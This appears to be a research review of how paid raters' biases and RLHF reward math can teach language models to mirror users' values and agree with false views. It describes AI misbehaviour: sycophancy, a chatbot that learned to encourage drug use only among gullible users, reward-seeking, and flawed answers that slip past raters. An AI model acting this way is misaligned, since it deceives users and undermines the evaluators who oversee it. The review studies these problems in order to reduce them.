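| Salvi and colleagues | 900 | Six personal facts | 48.7% higher odds (not significant) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 | Opinion and reasons, later also nine personal facts | +0.43 points |

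These results conflict less than they appear to. Salvi and colleagues ran only 150 debates with each version of GPT-4, so their wide interval is compatible with a large benefit or almost none. Their headline figure also compares a personalized AI with a human, which mixes the effect of the personal facts with GPT-4's general skill at arguing. In the UK study, the model without a profile could still infer what participants cared about from their replies. The study therefore compared a model that was given the participant's views at the start with one that could pick up some of them during the conversation.

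Other experiments are similarly mixed. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalized appeals raised more in donations than generic appeals in one study but not in the other, while appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worse in both. Together with the 2024 results on wrongly targeted messages, this suggests that a mismatch reduces persuasion more than a match increases it. That may partly explain the size of the difference Feinberg and Willer found between patriotism and fairness arguments, because many of the conservatives who read about fairness were reading a mismatched message.

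Hackenburg and colleagues also tested moral reframing by instructing models to use one of several strategies, including appealing to the audience's core moral values. The moral appeal worked significantly worse than a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The best strategy, supplying facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic instruction. A conversation about values may leave less room for facts, so moral reframing could be more persuasive than an argument in the wrong moral terms but less persuasive than one with more information.

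Much of that information was wrong. When researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Participants evidently did not need accurate claims to be persuaded, but the false claims do not seem to have helped either, since conditions with more of them were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The researchers did not ask participants which claims they doubted, so it is unclear whether they noticed the errors. Still, the experiment suggests that a model can get past a reader's checking by making many claims, without appealing to the reader's values.

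### Trust in an AI that takes your side

Studies of trust have mostly varied whether an AI agrees with its user. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) summarizes two sets of experiments. Rathje and colleagues found that brief conversations with an agreeable model made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Participants still rated the agreeable model's responses as higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues found that participants whose AI took their side in a conflict with another person became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted that AI more and rated it as less biased.

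The bias rating is the most telling of these results because Cheng's participants seem to have taken the AI's agreement as a sign of neutrality, which would give them no reason to correct for it. Someone who trusts a fellow church member at least knows that the trust rests on shared membership. Still, an AI that takes someone's side in a quarrel may not have appealed to any value deeper than the position itself. Reported trust is also only indirect evidence about checking, since people may trust an assistant and still verify its answers.

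People may also be open to an AI because it seems neutral. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people discussed 20 moral dilemmas with a chatbot that argued either from fixed moral rules or for whatever had the best overall consequences. The chatbots did not adapt to what participants already believed. Participants moved towards whichever theory their chatbot used, and the shift was still measurable two weeks later. The follow-up used the same dilemmas, so some of the lasting effect may come from remembering particular arguments. Even so, the result shows that an AI can change people's moral judgments without first matching their values.

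Batista and Griffiths add a complication to the idea that people misjudge agreeable answers through carelessness. Suppose a user has seen some initial data, d₀, and holds several possible explanations with different probabilities. The user picks one explanation and tells the chatbot, which replies with an example, d₁, that fits it. The user wrongly assumes that the example came from the world at large, and updates correctly on that assumption. Averaged over the explanations users might pick and the examples they might receive, the probability of any explanation h stays where it was:

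E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

Users as a group therefore get no closer to the truth, but each user keeps receiving examples that fit a favored explanation and becomes more confident in it. This can happen even when users are neither biased nor lazy.

Batista and Griffiths tested this idea by giving 557 people a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers are even. In each round they stated a guess, and a chatbot then supplied another sequence. A participant who guessed "increases by two" might receive 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the true rule. The rule was found by 5.9% of participants who used an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot, compared with 29.5% of those who received random sequences of even numbers. The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as one told to confirm their guesses.

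A number puzzle involves no moral values, but a memo can have the same defect. If the memo on school lunches reports only the towns where free meals worked, a rater can check every sentence carefully and still approve a misleading memo. The rater would need information from outside the text to notice the missing towns, although closer reading can help catch a multiplication error.

### Flaws in welcome arguments

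In the classic experiment on scrutiny, published in 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and one finding that they do not. Participants rated the study that supported their own view as more convincing and better conducted. The researchers swapped the two studies' methods for some participants, so differences in method could not explain the pattern. Participants also reported more extreme opinions afterwards. Later researchers have often found the same gap in ratings, but have not always found that opinions became more extreme.

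Wolfe and Kurby (2016), in *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*, found that people rated short informal arguments as sounder when they believed the claim. Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026), in *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation*, also found that 840 British adults rated identical arguments about immigration differently depending on their attitude to immigrants.

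Some of this may be reasonable. A person with good grounds for believing that executions do not deter murder has some reason to suspect an error in a study that finds they do, just as a physicist would suspect a faulty cable before accepting that a particle had traveled faster than light. That defense is weaker when the flaw is easy to see and unrelated to whether the conclusion is true.

In *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024) tested arguments with flaws of that kind. They asked 152 Americans how strongly they believed eight political claims, then had them rate one 75-word argument about each. Half of the arguments were good, a quarter relied on the endorsement of a well-known figure or organization, and a quarter were self-contradictory. One self-contradictory argument for legal abortion included, halfway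 through, the claim that abortion promotes the idea that human lives are disposable.

Participants did notice the quality of arguments. On a six-point scale, they rated good arguments 0.79 points above self-contradicting ones and 1.45 points above appeals to authority. But going from the strongest disbelief in a claim to the strongest belief changed an argument's rating by 1.95 points. That comparison makes belief look somewhat more influential than it usually is, because it spans the whole belief scale and most pairs of people differ by less. Moving two steps along the seven-point belief scale changed the rating by 0.65 points, less than the 0.79-point gap between good and self-contradicting arguments.

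Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann ran three similar experiments, which Hedrih (2025) describes in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*. In the first, participants' beliefs had roughly three times as much effect on their ratings of arguments as the quality of the arguments did. In the second, half of the participants rated the arguments before stating their beliefs. The results were the same, so stating their beliefs first had not put people in a partisan mood. In the third, the self-contradicting arguments for the left-leaning and right-leaning positions used essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Participants still rated the version that matched their politics higher, which the evidence could hardly explain because it was the same in both versions.

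Deans-Browne and colleagues found no sign that the effect of belief on ratings depended on the type of argument. Participants favored arguments on their own side by a similar amount whether the arguments were good or bad, so belief made them more lenient but no worse at telling the two apart. If value matching has the same effect, it still counts as value exploitation.

In experiments with formal logic, belief regularly changes how well people separate valid arguments from invalid ones, as well as how readily they accept arguments in general. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* describes a study by Evans and colleagues in which people judged whether a conclusion followed from its premises. When an invalid argument had a believable conclusion, people accepted it about 90% of the time. They also rejected some valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions,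 but that effect was weaker.

For everyday arguments, the answer partly depends on the statistical method. Deans-Browne and Singmann (2023), in *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, reanalyzed ratings with signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general readiness to say yes. They first converted each rating into a verdict of strong or weak. In this analysis, people with stronger beliefs were better at telling good arguments from bad ones, which the researchers had not expected. Even if the gap in average ratings between good and bad arguments is the same at every level of belief, the gap in verdicts can vary, depending on how many ratings lie near the cut-off. Approval is often yes or no, so the choice of analysis could determine whether a developer sees that evaluators have become worse at telling good outputs from bad.

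In nearly all these experiments, the welcome and unwelcome arguments also reached opposite conclusions, so the results concern belief in a conclusion, which is different from sharing a value. A value-matched answer can reach the same conclusion as its rival and differ only in moral vocabulary, as two memos in favor of free lunches might. *Differential Bias* (2022) cites one closer line of work, by Diana and colleagues, who used the fit between a student's values and those in a political argument to predict whether confirmation bias would affect the student's rating. The finding supports a link between values and biased assessment, though it doesn't isolate the effect of rewording a fixed argument.

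### Does expertise protect?

Experts know more ways an argument can go wrong, but they can apply that knowledge selectively. In 1977, the psychologist Michael Mahoney sent journal reviewers manuscripts that described the same experimental procedure but different results. Reviewers were much harder on manuscripts whose results contradicted their own theoretical outlook, even though it was their job to scrutinize the methods. The convictions involved were professional rather than moral.

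There is less evidence on how values affect experts' judgment. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh list a 2017 study of domain experts by Andrews and colleagues among the research suggesting that arguments persuade better when they fit the audience's principles, but that research is about persuasion, not about detecting errors. General education doesn't seem to make much difference. Hedrih reports that Deans-Browne and Singmann's results held in their second experiment, where participants were significantly less educated.

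Knowledge may matter more for particular subjects. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) mentions an experiment in which the persuasiveness of deceptive AI arguments varied with how much participants knew about the topic. This would make sense if people need the relevant facts to notice some flaws. A lawyer can recognize a misstated rule on assisted dying that most raters would miss. But any rater could have multiplied the cost of school lunches by three, so lack of expertise was not the problem there.

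### From experiments to paid raters

Like raters, the participants in many of these experiments were paid. Several of the research teams recruited them through Prolific, an online platform. Raters may have more reason to be careful, because an employer can compare their work with known answers and drop those who do badly. But they may also judge hundreds of texts, while Deans-Browne's participants read eight short arguments.

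Raters often read quickly, but giving them more time may not solve the problem. They could use it to do a calculation, or to find reasons to keep their first impression. *Reasoning about climate change* tested how deliberation affects judgments of arguments for and against human-caused warming. The results for the arguments against it fitted the theory that deliberation brings judgments closer to what people already believe, but deliberation made no significant difference to judgments of the arguments in favor.

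Raters judge text, so experiments that ask people to rate messages are more relevant to them than experiments that measure changes of opinion. The two kinds of result can differ. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, people rated an AI-written iPhone advertisement as more effective when it matched their personality, and a political speech as more effective when its moral appeal matched their politics, but matching did not significantly raise the amount they were willing to pay in either case. The small effects of personalization on political opinions are therefore weak evidence that its effects on ratings are also small. However, these messages contained no planted flaws, and people who found a matched message more effective may have been right about its effect on them.

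Most of these experiments did not use side-by-side comparison, which could help raters or hurt them. If two memos give different totals for the same scheme, a rater can tell that at least one is wrong. If both memos contain the same error, the rater gets no such warning and may choose between them by moral tone. Deans-Browne and Singmann had 49 people, mostly Democrats, compare good and bad arguments side by side, but only to check their materials before the main experiments.

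Averages from Deans-Browne and colleagues allow a rough estimate of when a rater's beliefs could reverse a comparison between two arguments. Suppose a rater sees a self-contradicting argument for their own side and a good argument for the other side, and a neutral rater would score the good one 0.79 points higher. Each step of belief away from the neutral midpoint raises the score of the argument for the rater's own side by about 0.30 points and lowers the other argument's score by about 0.35. One step from neutral, the good argument's lead shrinks to 0.14 points, and at two steps the flawed argument leads by 0.51. If the flawed argument were instead an appeal to authority, it would start 1.45 points behind and win only with raters at the very end of the scale.

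The calculation assumes that raters would score two arguments shown together as they score them separately, but seeing both at once may change the scores. It also covers only answers on opposite sides of an issue. When both answers reach the same conclusion, any bonus for shared moral vocabulary is probably smaller, but even a small bonus could decide a close comparison.

Bias in human scores can also carry over into automatic scoring systems. *Differential Bias* cites a 2018 study by Amorim and colleagues, who found that confirmation bias affected how students marked one another's essays. Systems built on those marks then reproduced the bias.

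## How can training on approval teach a model to mirror values?

A mild preference among raters can become a strong habit in a model trained on their choices. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains this in two steps. Raters' comparisons determine which answers earn a high reward, and training then makes those answers more common. The paper is about models agreeing with a false view that the user has stated or implied, but its first theorem holds for any measurable feature of an answer, such as the moral vocabulary of the school lunch memo.

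### From comparisons to rewards

Developers commonly turn comparisons into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking items by paired comparisons. The probability that raters prefer answer y to answer y′ depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(y beats y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here x is the prompt, r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to that prompt, and σ is an S-shaped function that converts any number into a probability. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer with a reward one unit higher than the other's wins 73% of comparisons, and one with a reward two units higher wins 88%.

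Training a reward model means finding the rewards that would make the evaluators' choices most probable. If one answer beats another in a share p of comparisons, its reward is higher by the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). An answer that wins 80% of the time therefore leads by ln 4, or about 1.39. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) point out in *Alignment Tampering* that comparisons show which answer is judged better but not why. Accuracy and a moral tone the evaluator likes can therefore produce the same lead.

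### From rewards to behavior

Developers then adjust the model to earn more reward without moving too far from its starting point, the base model. Shapira and colleagues write this goal as maximizing

average reward − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base)

In this expression, π stands for the probabilities that the trained model gives to each possible answer, and π_base for the base model's probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two differ. The number β sets the strength of the training pressure, because a larger β makes the penalty for moving away smaller. The best possible solution is

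π(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · exp(βr(x, y))

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Training multiplies the base probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%.

Suppose a base model agrees with a user's false view 30% of the time and corrects it 70% of the time, and agreement earns one extra unit of reward. The odds of agreement start at 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. At β = 1, training multiplies these odds by e, about 2.72. The odds rise to 1.16, which is an agreement rate of 54%. At β = 2, the multiplier is e², about 7.39, and the agreement rate rises to 76%.

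The first theorem generalizes this calculation. Let g(x, y) measure any feature of an answer, for instance 1 if it agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. Then

change in the average of g = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z

Cov is the covariance over the base model's answers, and it is positive when answers with more of the feature tend to have larger multipliers. Z, the average multiplier, is always positive, so the feature becomes more common exactly when the covariance is positive.

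For a yes-or-no feature that appears in a share p of the base model's answers, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the average multiplier with the feature and the average without it. In the example at β = 1, that is 0.3 × 0.7 × (2.72 − 1), or 0.36. Dividing by Z, which is 1.52, gives 0.24, so the feature's share rises by 24 percentage points, from 30% to 54%.

The term p(1 − p) is close to zero when the base model almost never agrees with false views. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge is effectively safe from amplification. However, this protection weakens as β grows. A model that starts at 1% agreement reaches only 2.7% at β = 1 and 6.9% at β = 2, but 99.6% at β = 10. A feature is completely safe from amplification only if it never appears in the base model's answers.

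Values of β around 10 are realistic. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report typical settings that correspond to a β between 10 and 100 in the notation used here. They calculate that if 80% of raters prefer one of two answers and the base model had no preference, a fully optimized model with a β of 10 gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. Actual training may stop well before this optimum.

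Developers can also use a reward model without further training through best-of-N selection, in which they draw N answers from the base model and keep the one with the highest score. In the example, an agreeing answer is chosen whenever at least one of the N agrees, so the agreement rate is 1 − 0.7^N. It reaches 51% with two answers, 76% with four and 94% with eight. The size of the reward for agreement makes no difference here, because selection depends only on rank. When answers also differ in other qualities, some corrections outscore some agreeing answers, and the agreement rate rises more slowly.

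### Which preferences favor agreement?

Raters can create a reward for agreement only through comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one, which Shapira and colleagues call mixed pairs. Their measure of raters' bias for a given prompt is

B(x) = average over mixed pairs of ln(P / (1 − P))

where P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer in a pair. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes raters' choices exactly, B(x) equals the gap between the average reward for agreeing answers and the average reward for correcting ones. Under weak training pressure, agreement rises if this gap is positive and falls if it is negative.

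Because B(x) averages log-odds, a few heavy defeats can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers are tactful and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are crude flattery and win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of mixed comparisons, but B(x) is −0.09, so a developer who looked only at this average would expect training to reduce agreement.

Training would reduce agreement only when β is below about 0.1, and then only slightly. At β = 1, agreement would rise from 30% to 37%, and at β = 2 to 46%, because training discards the crude flattery and keeps the tactful agreement. The exponential multiplier gives most weight to the highest-scoring answers, so when training pressure is strong, the average score gap can wrongly predict whether agreement will rise or fall. Raters' dislike of obvious pandering therefore offers little protection against subtle pandering.

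### Can the model tell whose values are at stake?

So far, the calculations have treated raters as a single group. Now suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of raters hold view P and 40% hold view Q. They compare two otherwise equally good answers, one slanted toward P and the other toward Q, and each rater prefers the answer slanted their own way 80% of the time.

If the prompt doesn't reveal the rater's view, the reward model can learn only the average preference. The P slant wins 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 56% of comparisons, so its reward is 0.24 higher than the other slant's. The model trained on these rewards learns to favor the majority's slant for every user.

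If the prompt does reveal the rater's view, the reward model can learn a separate preference for each kind of prompt. The matching slant now wins 80% of comparisons and gets a reward 1.39 higher, so the model being trained learns to mirror the views of whoever is asking. The table assumes a base model that uses each slant half the time.

| Training pressure | View hidden: answers slanted towards P | View revealed: answers slanted the rater's way |
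|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| β = 1 | 56% | 80% |
| β = 2 | 62% | 94% |
| β = 10 | 92% | over 99.99% |

Individual raters behave the same way in both columns, so the difference comes entirely from what the prompt reveals. Developers also have a reason to prefer the second arrangement. A model that mirrors each rater wins 80% of comparisons against the opposite slant, compared with 56% for a model that always favors P.

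Even a weak clue to the rater's views can produce a strong slant. If a prompt's wording makes it 55% likely that the rater holds view Q, answers slanted towards Q win 53% of comparisons on such prompts. Their reward lead is only 0.12, but at β = 10 the model would still slant 77% of its answers towards Q.

When raters' views are hidden, the larger group's preference does not always win. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that Bradley–Terry training combines hidden differences between raters using a voting rule called the Borda count, which here scores an answer by how often it beats the alternatives across the whole pool of raters. If the 60% who hold view P prefer their own slant only 55% of the time and the 40% who hold view Q prefer theirs 95% of the time, the Q slant wins 65% of comparisons, so a minority with more consistent preferences can set the slant for everyone.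 *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of training on preferences contains a collective decision rule of this kind, whether or not its designers chose one deliberately.

To test what happens when a model can tell whom it needs to please, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The chatbot learned to infer users' opinions from their political questions and agree strongly, even with extreme views. In another test, users sought encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use, but only 2% of them would reward the chatbot for giving it. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and behave properly with the rest.

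The simulated users' short descriptions often hinted that the easily influenced ones were gullible. The result also held without that hint, but users still differed in some way the model could detect. Real prompts may contain fainter clues. Williams and colleagues expect paid annotators to be harder to target than users, except when the annotators hold the conversations themselves.

### Support for the user and self-agreement

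Shapira and colleagues distinguish two reasons raters might prefer an answer that agrees with the user. They may reward support, choosing the answer that seems kinder or helps the user save face, even if they think the user is wrong. Or they may reward self-agreement, choosing the answer that matches their own belief, which favors the user only when rater and user share that belief. If a user supports free school lunches and the rater opposes them, the rater could reward a memo in favor of them for the first reason but not the second.

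Both motives can produce a positive B(x), so you can't tell from a reward model's preference for agreement which one caused it. The distinction affects who should do the rating. Under author-coupled labelling, the rater always shares the user's view. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that this makes both reward models and trained models more sycophantic than independent labelling does.

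In the invented pool of raters, independent labelling would nearly eliminate the reward for mirroring the prompt author's view, but answers slanted toward the majority's view would keep their advantage. Suppose raters respond only to agreement with their own views, and every prompt makes its author's view clear. If authors rate the answers to their own prompts, the slant matching the author wins 80% of comparisons. If independent raters from the same pool judge the answers, the matching slant wins 56% of the time when the author holds view P and 44% when the author holds view Q, or 51.2% averaged over authors.

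Suppose raters were motivated only by a wish to support the user, and backed whatever view the user expressed 80% of the time. Responses slanted toward that view would win 80% of comparisons whether the raters were the users themselves or independent. Using independent raters therefore addresses people's preference for responses that agree with them, but may do little about politeness.

The conjecture is plausible, because in experiments people rated arguments for their own side as stronger. But people who rate responses to their own prompts may also have reasons to be stricter than independent raters. For example, someone who has asked how to fund a lunch scheme may need the right budget and know enough about the town to spot a wrong one. Crowd-workers who write prompts to fill a quota may not express their own convictions at all.

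An experiment comparing the two arrangements would also need to separate the raters' motives. People probably enjoy being supported more than watching an assistant support a stranger, so author-coupled ratings could favor agreement more strongly even if raters don't prefer answers that match their own views. Researchers could address this by recording each independent rater's own view and checking whether the preference for answers that agree with the user disappears when the rater and user disagree.

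### How often do reward models favor agreement?

Shapira and colleagues tested whether three public reward models give higher scores to responses that agree with the user. The models were trained on human comparisons and had between about 0.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The tests used factual questions with a user's mistaken guess added, and conversations in which the user challenged the assistant's first answer. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that the answer is probably yes.

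For each prompt, the researchers had a language model write 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that put accuracy first. They then compared the average scores that three reward models gave the two groups. The supportive answers scored higher on about 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

The reward favored correction on most prompts. A developer who averaged over all the prompts could find that the reward model rewards accuracy and overlook the third or so on which it does the opposite.

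Some of the measured tilt towards agreement could be a preference for style, because the instructions used to produce agreeing answers may also have made them warmer or more confident, and the researchers did not control for length or emotional tone. The prompt types also include one in which the user suggests the correct answer, and one sample prompt asks for the model's favorite color. If the count included prompts like these, a tilt towards agreement on them would not be a preference for falsehood.

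The researchers next tested whether the tilt predicted behavior. They divided the prompts into those where the reward favored agreement and those where it favored correction, then applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different language model. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on the first group of prompts and less sycophantic on the second, as the theory predicts.

The same reward model measured the tilt and selected the answers, so we should expect some match between the two. The test is still informative, because the averages came from answers that another model was instructed to write, and best-of-N depends on the highest-scoring answers rather than the average. Shapira and colleagues also found that a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than its predecessor. That finding compares only one pair of models, so it is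 weaker evidence about RLHF in general.

### Does more matching mean more flawed answers?

The theorems explain how value matching spreads, but not when it becomes value exploitation. Whether training on approval increases the number of flawed answers depends on how raters treat flaws in answers they like.

Suppose half of a base model's answers contain a flaw and, independently, 30% match the rater's values. The rater gives one unit of reward for a match. In the first version of this example, the rater notices every flaw and deducts one unit for a flawed answer. In the second, the rater deducts one unit for flaws in answers that don't match, but misses flaws in answers that do.

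| Training pressure | Flaws always noticed: matched | Flaws always noticed: flawed | Flaws missed in matched answers: matched | Flaws missed in matched answers: flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| β = 1 | 54% | 27% | 63% | 41% |
| β = 2 | 76% | 12% | 85% | 44% |

When raters always notice flaws, the model becomes more accurate as it learns to match their values. Its answers may be slanted, but it has not learned to substitute matching for good work. When raters miss flaws in answers that match their values, training at first reduces the share of flawed answers, because it discards the unmatched answers whose flaws raters did notice. As training pressure increases, almost every answer matches the raters' values, and the share of flawed answers climbs back towards 50%. A developer who tracked errors only early in training could wrongly expect the improvement to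 continue.

How closely real raters resemble either version is an empirical question. Shapira and colleagues take raters' preferences as given, and their theory does not predict how carefully raters check.

### Where real training departs from the theory

The exact formulas assume that training finds the best probabilities for each prompt separately. But one set of weights handles every prompt, so a habit learned on some prompts can carry over to others. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) demonstrated this in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* with a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a hint about the answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model answered correctly.

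When the hints in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, changing the hint had almost no effect on its answers. No rater had rewarded agreement. Optimizing each prompt separately would have reduced agreement with wrong hints, because such agreement earned no reward. Following the hint was apparently easier to learn than doing the arithmetic, and it led to rewarded answers often enough that the model also did it when the hint was wrong. Similarly, if users are usually right, a model could learn to defer to them even when raters care only about accuracy.

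Soubki and colleagues tracked the change with a covariance rule that biologists call the Price equation. Under this rule, a training step changes a trait's average level by the covariance between the trait and the factor by which the step multiplies each answer's probability. The rule resembles the first theorem above, but it applies to actual training steps instead of an ideal end point. Its estimates came within 0.033 of the measured change in hint-following, on a scale where 1 means that the hint fully determines the answer. The rule accounts for changes from one version of a model to the next but does not forecast the rest of a training run. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces another framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

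The theory also assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to fit them. Even then, the Bradley–Terry formula may not describe the choices of a mixed group of raters, because it gives each answer a single score. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four possible answers in which B(x) is positive but the learned reward favors correction.

They also prove that a large enough bias survives such errors. Let ε be the average error in the reward model's predicted win rates on mixed pairs, and suppose that all the true and predicted rates lie between δ and 1 − δ. The reward gap is then at least

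B(x) − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

The deduction is 0.22 if the average error is two percentage points and win rates are between 10% and 90%. That would almost cancel the lead of 0.24 in the example with hidden raters, but it would leave most of the lead of 1.39 when the prompt reveals the rater. The prediction that a model will mirror a visible rater is therefore more robust than the prediction for hidden raters.

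Commercial developers rarely rely on one reward. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI says it combines signals for correctness, safety, user approval and other goals, and that the result depends on how they are weighted. It believes the update's changes, including the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. If, for example, the main signal penalized agreement with false views by 0.5 units and user ratings rewarded it by 1.39, training would reduce agreement when user ratings made up less than about 26% of the combined reward and increase it when they made up more. A modest change in the weights could therefore reverse the direction of training, even if neither signal changed.

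Replacing human raters with a model does not necessarily remove the bias toward sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for feedback based on explicit rules or oversight by models, which could avoid inheriting raters' biases. But *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to the preferences of Gemma, a Google model that judged answers under Anthropic's written constitution for Claude. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, yet the reward model gave it a positive weight. Because this reward model was built from a rubric of named behaviors, the researchers could see the unwanted weight and constrain it, which is harder to do with an ordinary reward model.

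Finally, a model might learn about its evaluators from documents it read in training rather than from the prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) defines a reward-seeker as a model that optimizes for what it believes the grader rewards, and that belief could come from such documents. It is unclear how common this is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), the blogger vigji tried to replicate the paper's results with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.

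## Do human ratings reward agreement with the user or with the rater?

Most of the evidence on raters' preferences comes from public comparison datasets, and most of it concerns agreement with the user. Researchers know less about agreement with the rater's own values, partly because few datasets record those values.

### The standard account

The standard account traces sycophancy to raters who prefer answers that agree with the user. Its main support comes from Sharma and colleagues, who analyzed 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness portion of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. A feature scored +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if answer B did and 0 if they were level. The researchers then fitted a Bayesian logistic regression:

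P(A beats B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is a feature's score, and each α is its weight, meaning how much the feature helps an answer get chosen when the other features are equal. On held-out pairs, the regression predicted 71.3% of choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was one of the strongest predictors of which answer raters preferred. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. Even the strongest feature raised an answer's chance of winning by only about six percentage points, from 50% to roughly 56%. Matching the user remained one of the strongest predictors when the researchers left out parts of the data or individual features, although an authoritative tone was sometimes a better predictor.

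Six points matter little in one comparison, but strong training can turn even a preference of that size into a habit.

The regression can't prove that matching caused the choices, because agreeable answers may share some other quality that isn't on the list. It also measures only agreement with the user, not with the rater. HH-RLHF does not record what the crowd-workers believed, and the instruction to choose as if they had written the request may have encouraged them to take the user's side.

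### Optimizing against a reward model

Sharma and colleagues next tested whether optimizing against a reward model makes answers more sycophantic. They used Claude 2's reward model, which was trained on human choices about helpfulness and AI judgments about harmlessness. When they used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers, picking from more answers made the chosen one less likely to adopt a user's mistaken guess or repeat a user's wrong attribution of a poem. As Claude 2 went through reinforcement learning, however, it repeated wrong attributions more often and tailored its feedback more to what the user liked.

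A comparison with a modified reward model is easier to interpret. The researchers added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation before the reward model scored it. Given the same candidate answers, this version consistently selected less sycophantic ones than the original did, so the original had scored more sycophantic answers above less sycophantic ones. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed too.

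Another of their experiments separated the rater from the user. Each of 266 prompts stated a misconception, for example that the sun is yellow when viewed from space. Five crowd-workers, none of them the user in the prompt, compared an answer that endorsed the misconception with one that corrected and explained it. They could not look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for misconceptions that Claude 2 had rated more likely to be true.

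These raters had little reason to flatter a stranger, but some may have shared the misconception, and the researchers did not ask whether they did. A vote for the false answer could therefore reflect the rater's own belief, sympathy for the user or the quality of the writing. The false answers were also unusually persuasive because the researchers had selected each one from 4,096 attempts.

### Agreement where correction was due

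Agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. Sharma and colleagues' regression adjusts for truthfulness, but it does not separate cases where the user was right from cases where the user was wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a grader to make that distinction.

The grader is a language model that first labels the user's claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, religious or value-based, or unverifiable. It then rates the answer's agreeability on a seven-point scale from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). Fixed rules then use both labels to flag agreement as inappropriate only if the claim called for correction. An answer can be flagged even if it doesn't say that the user is right, for instance if it drafts a letter that exaggerates the user's qualifications.

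Three of the paper's authors checked 299 answers, and the grader matched their majority verdict on 275. In all 24 mismatches the grader flagged an answer that the majority had accepted, so it probably overstates how common the fault is.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied the grader to three datasets. The gap in agreeability is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The last column gives the same difference for inappropriate agreement.

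| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap in agreeability | Gap in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% | +2.3% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% | +2.0% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% | +0.1% |

The gaps were often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as +14.5% on valid factual claims in HH-RLHF. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was +23.4% in Chatbot Arena, +3.4% in HH-RLHF and −2.3% in Community Alignment. If annotators generally preferred agreement, they should also favor it when the user is wrong, and in every dataset. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the results weaken the simple account that models learn to flatter from human preference data because annotators generally prefer agreement.

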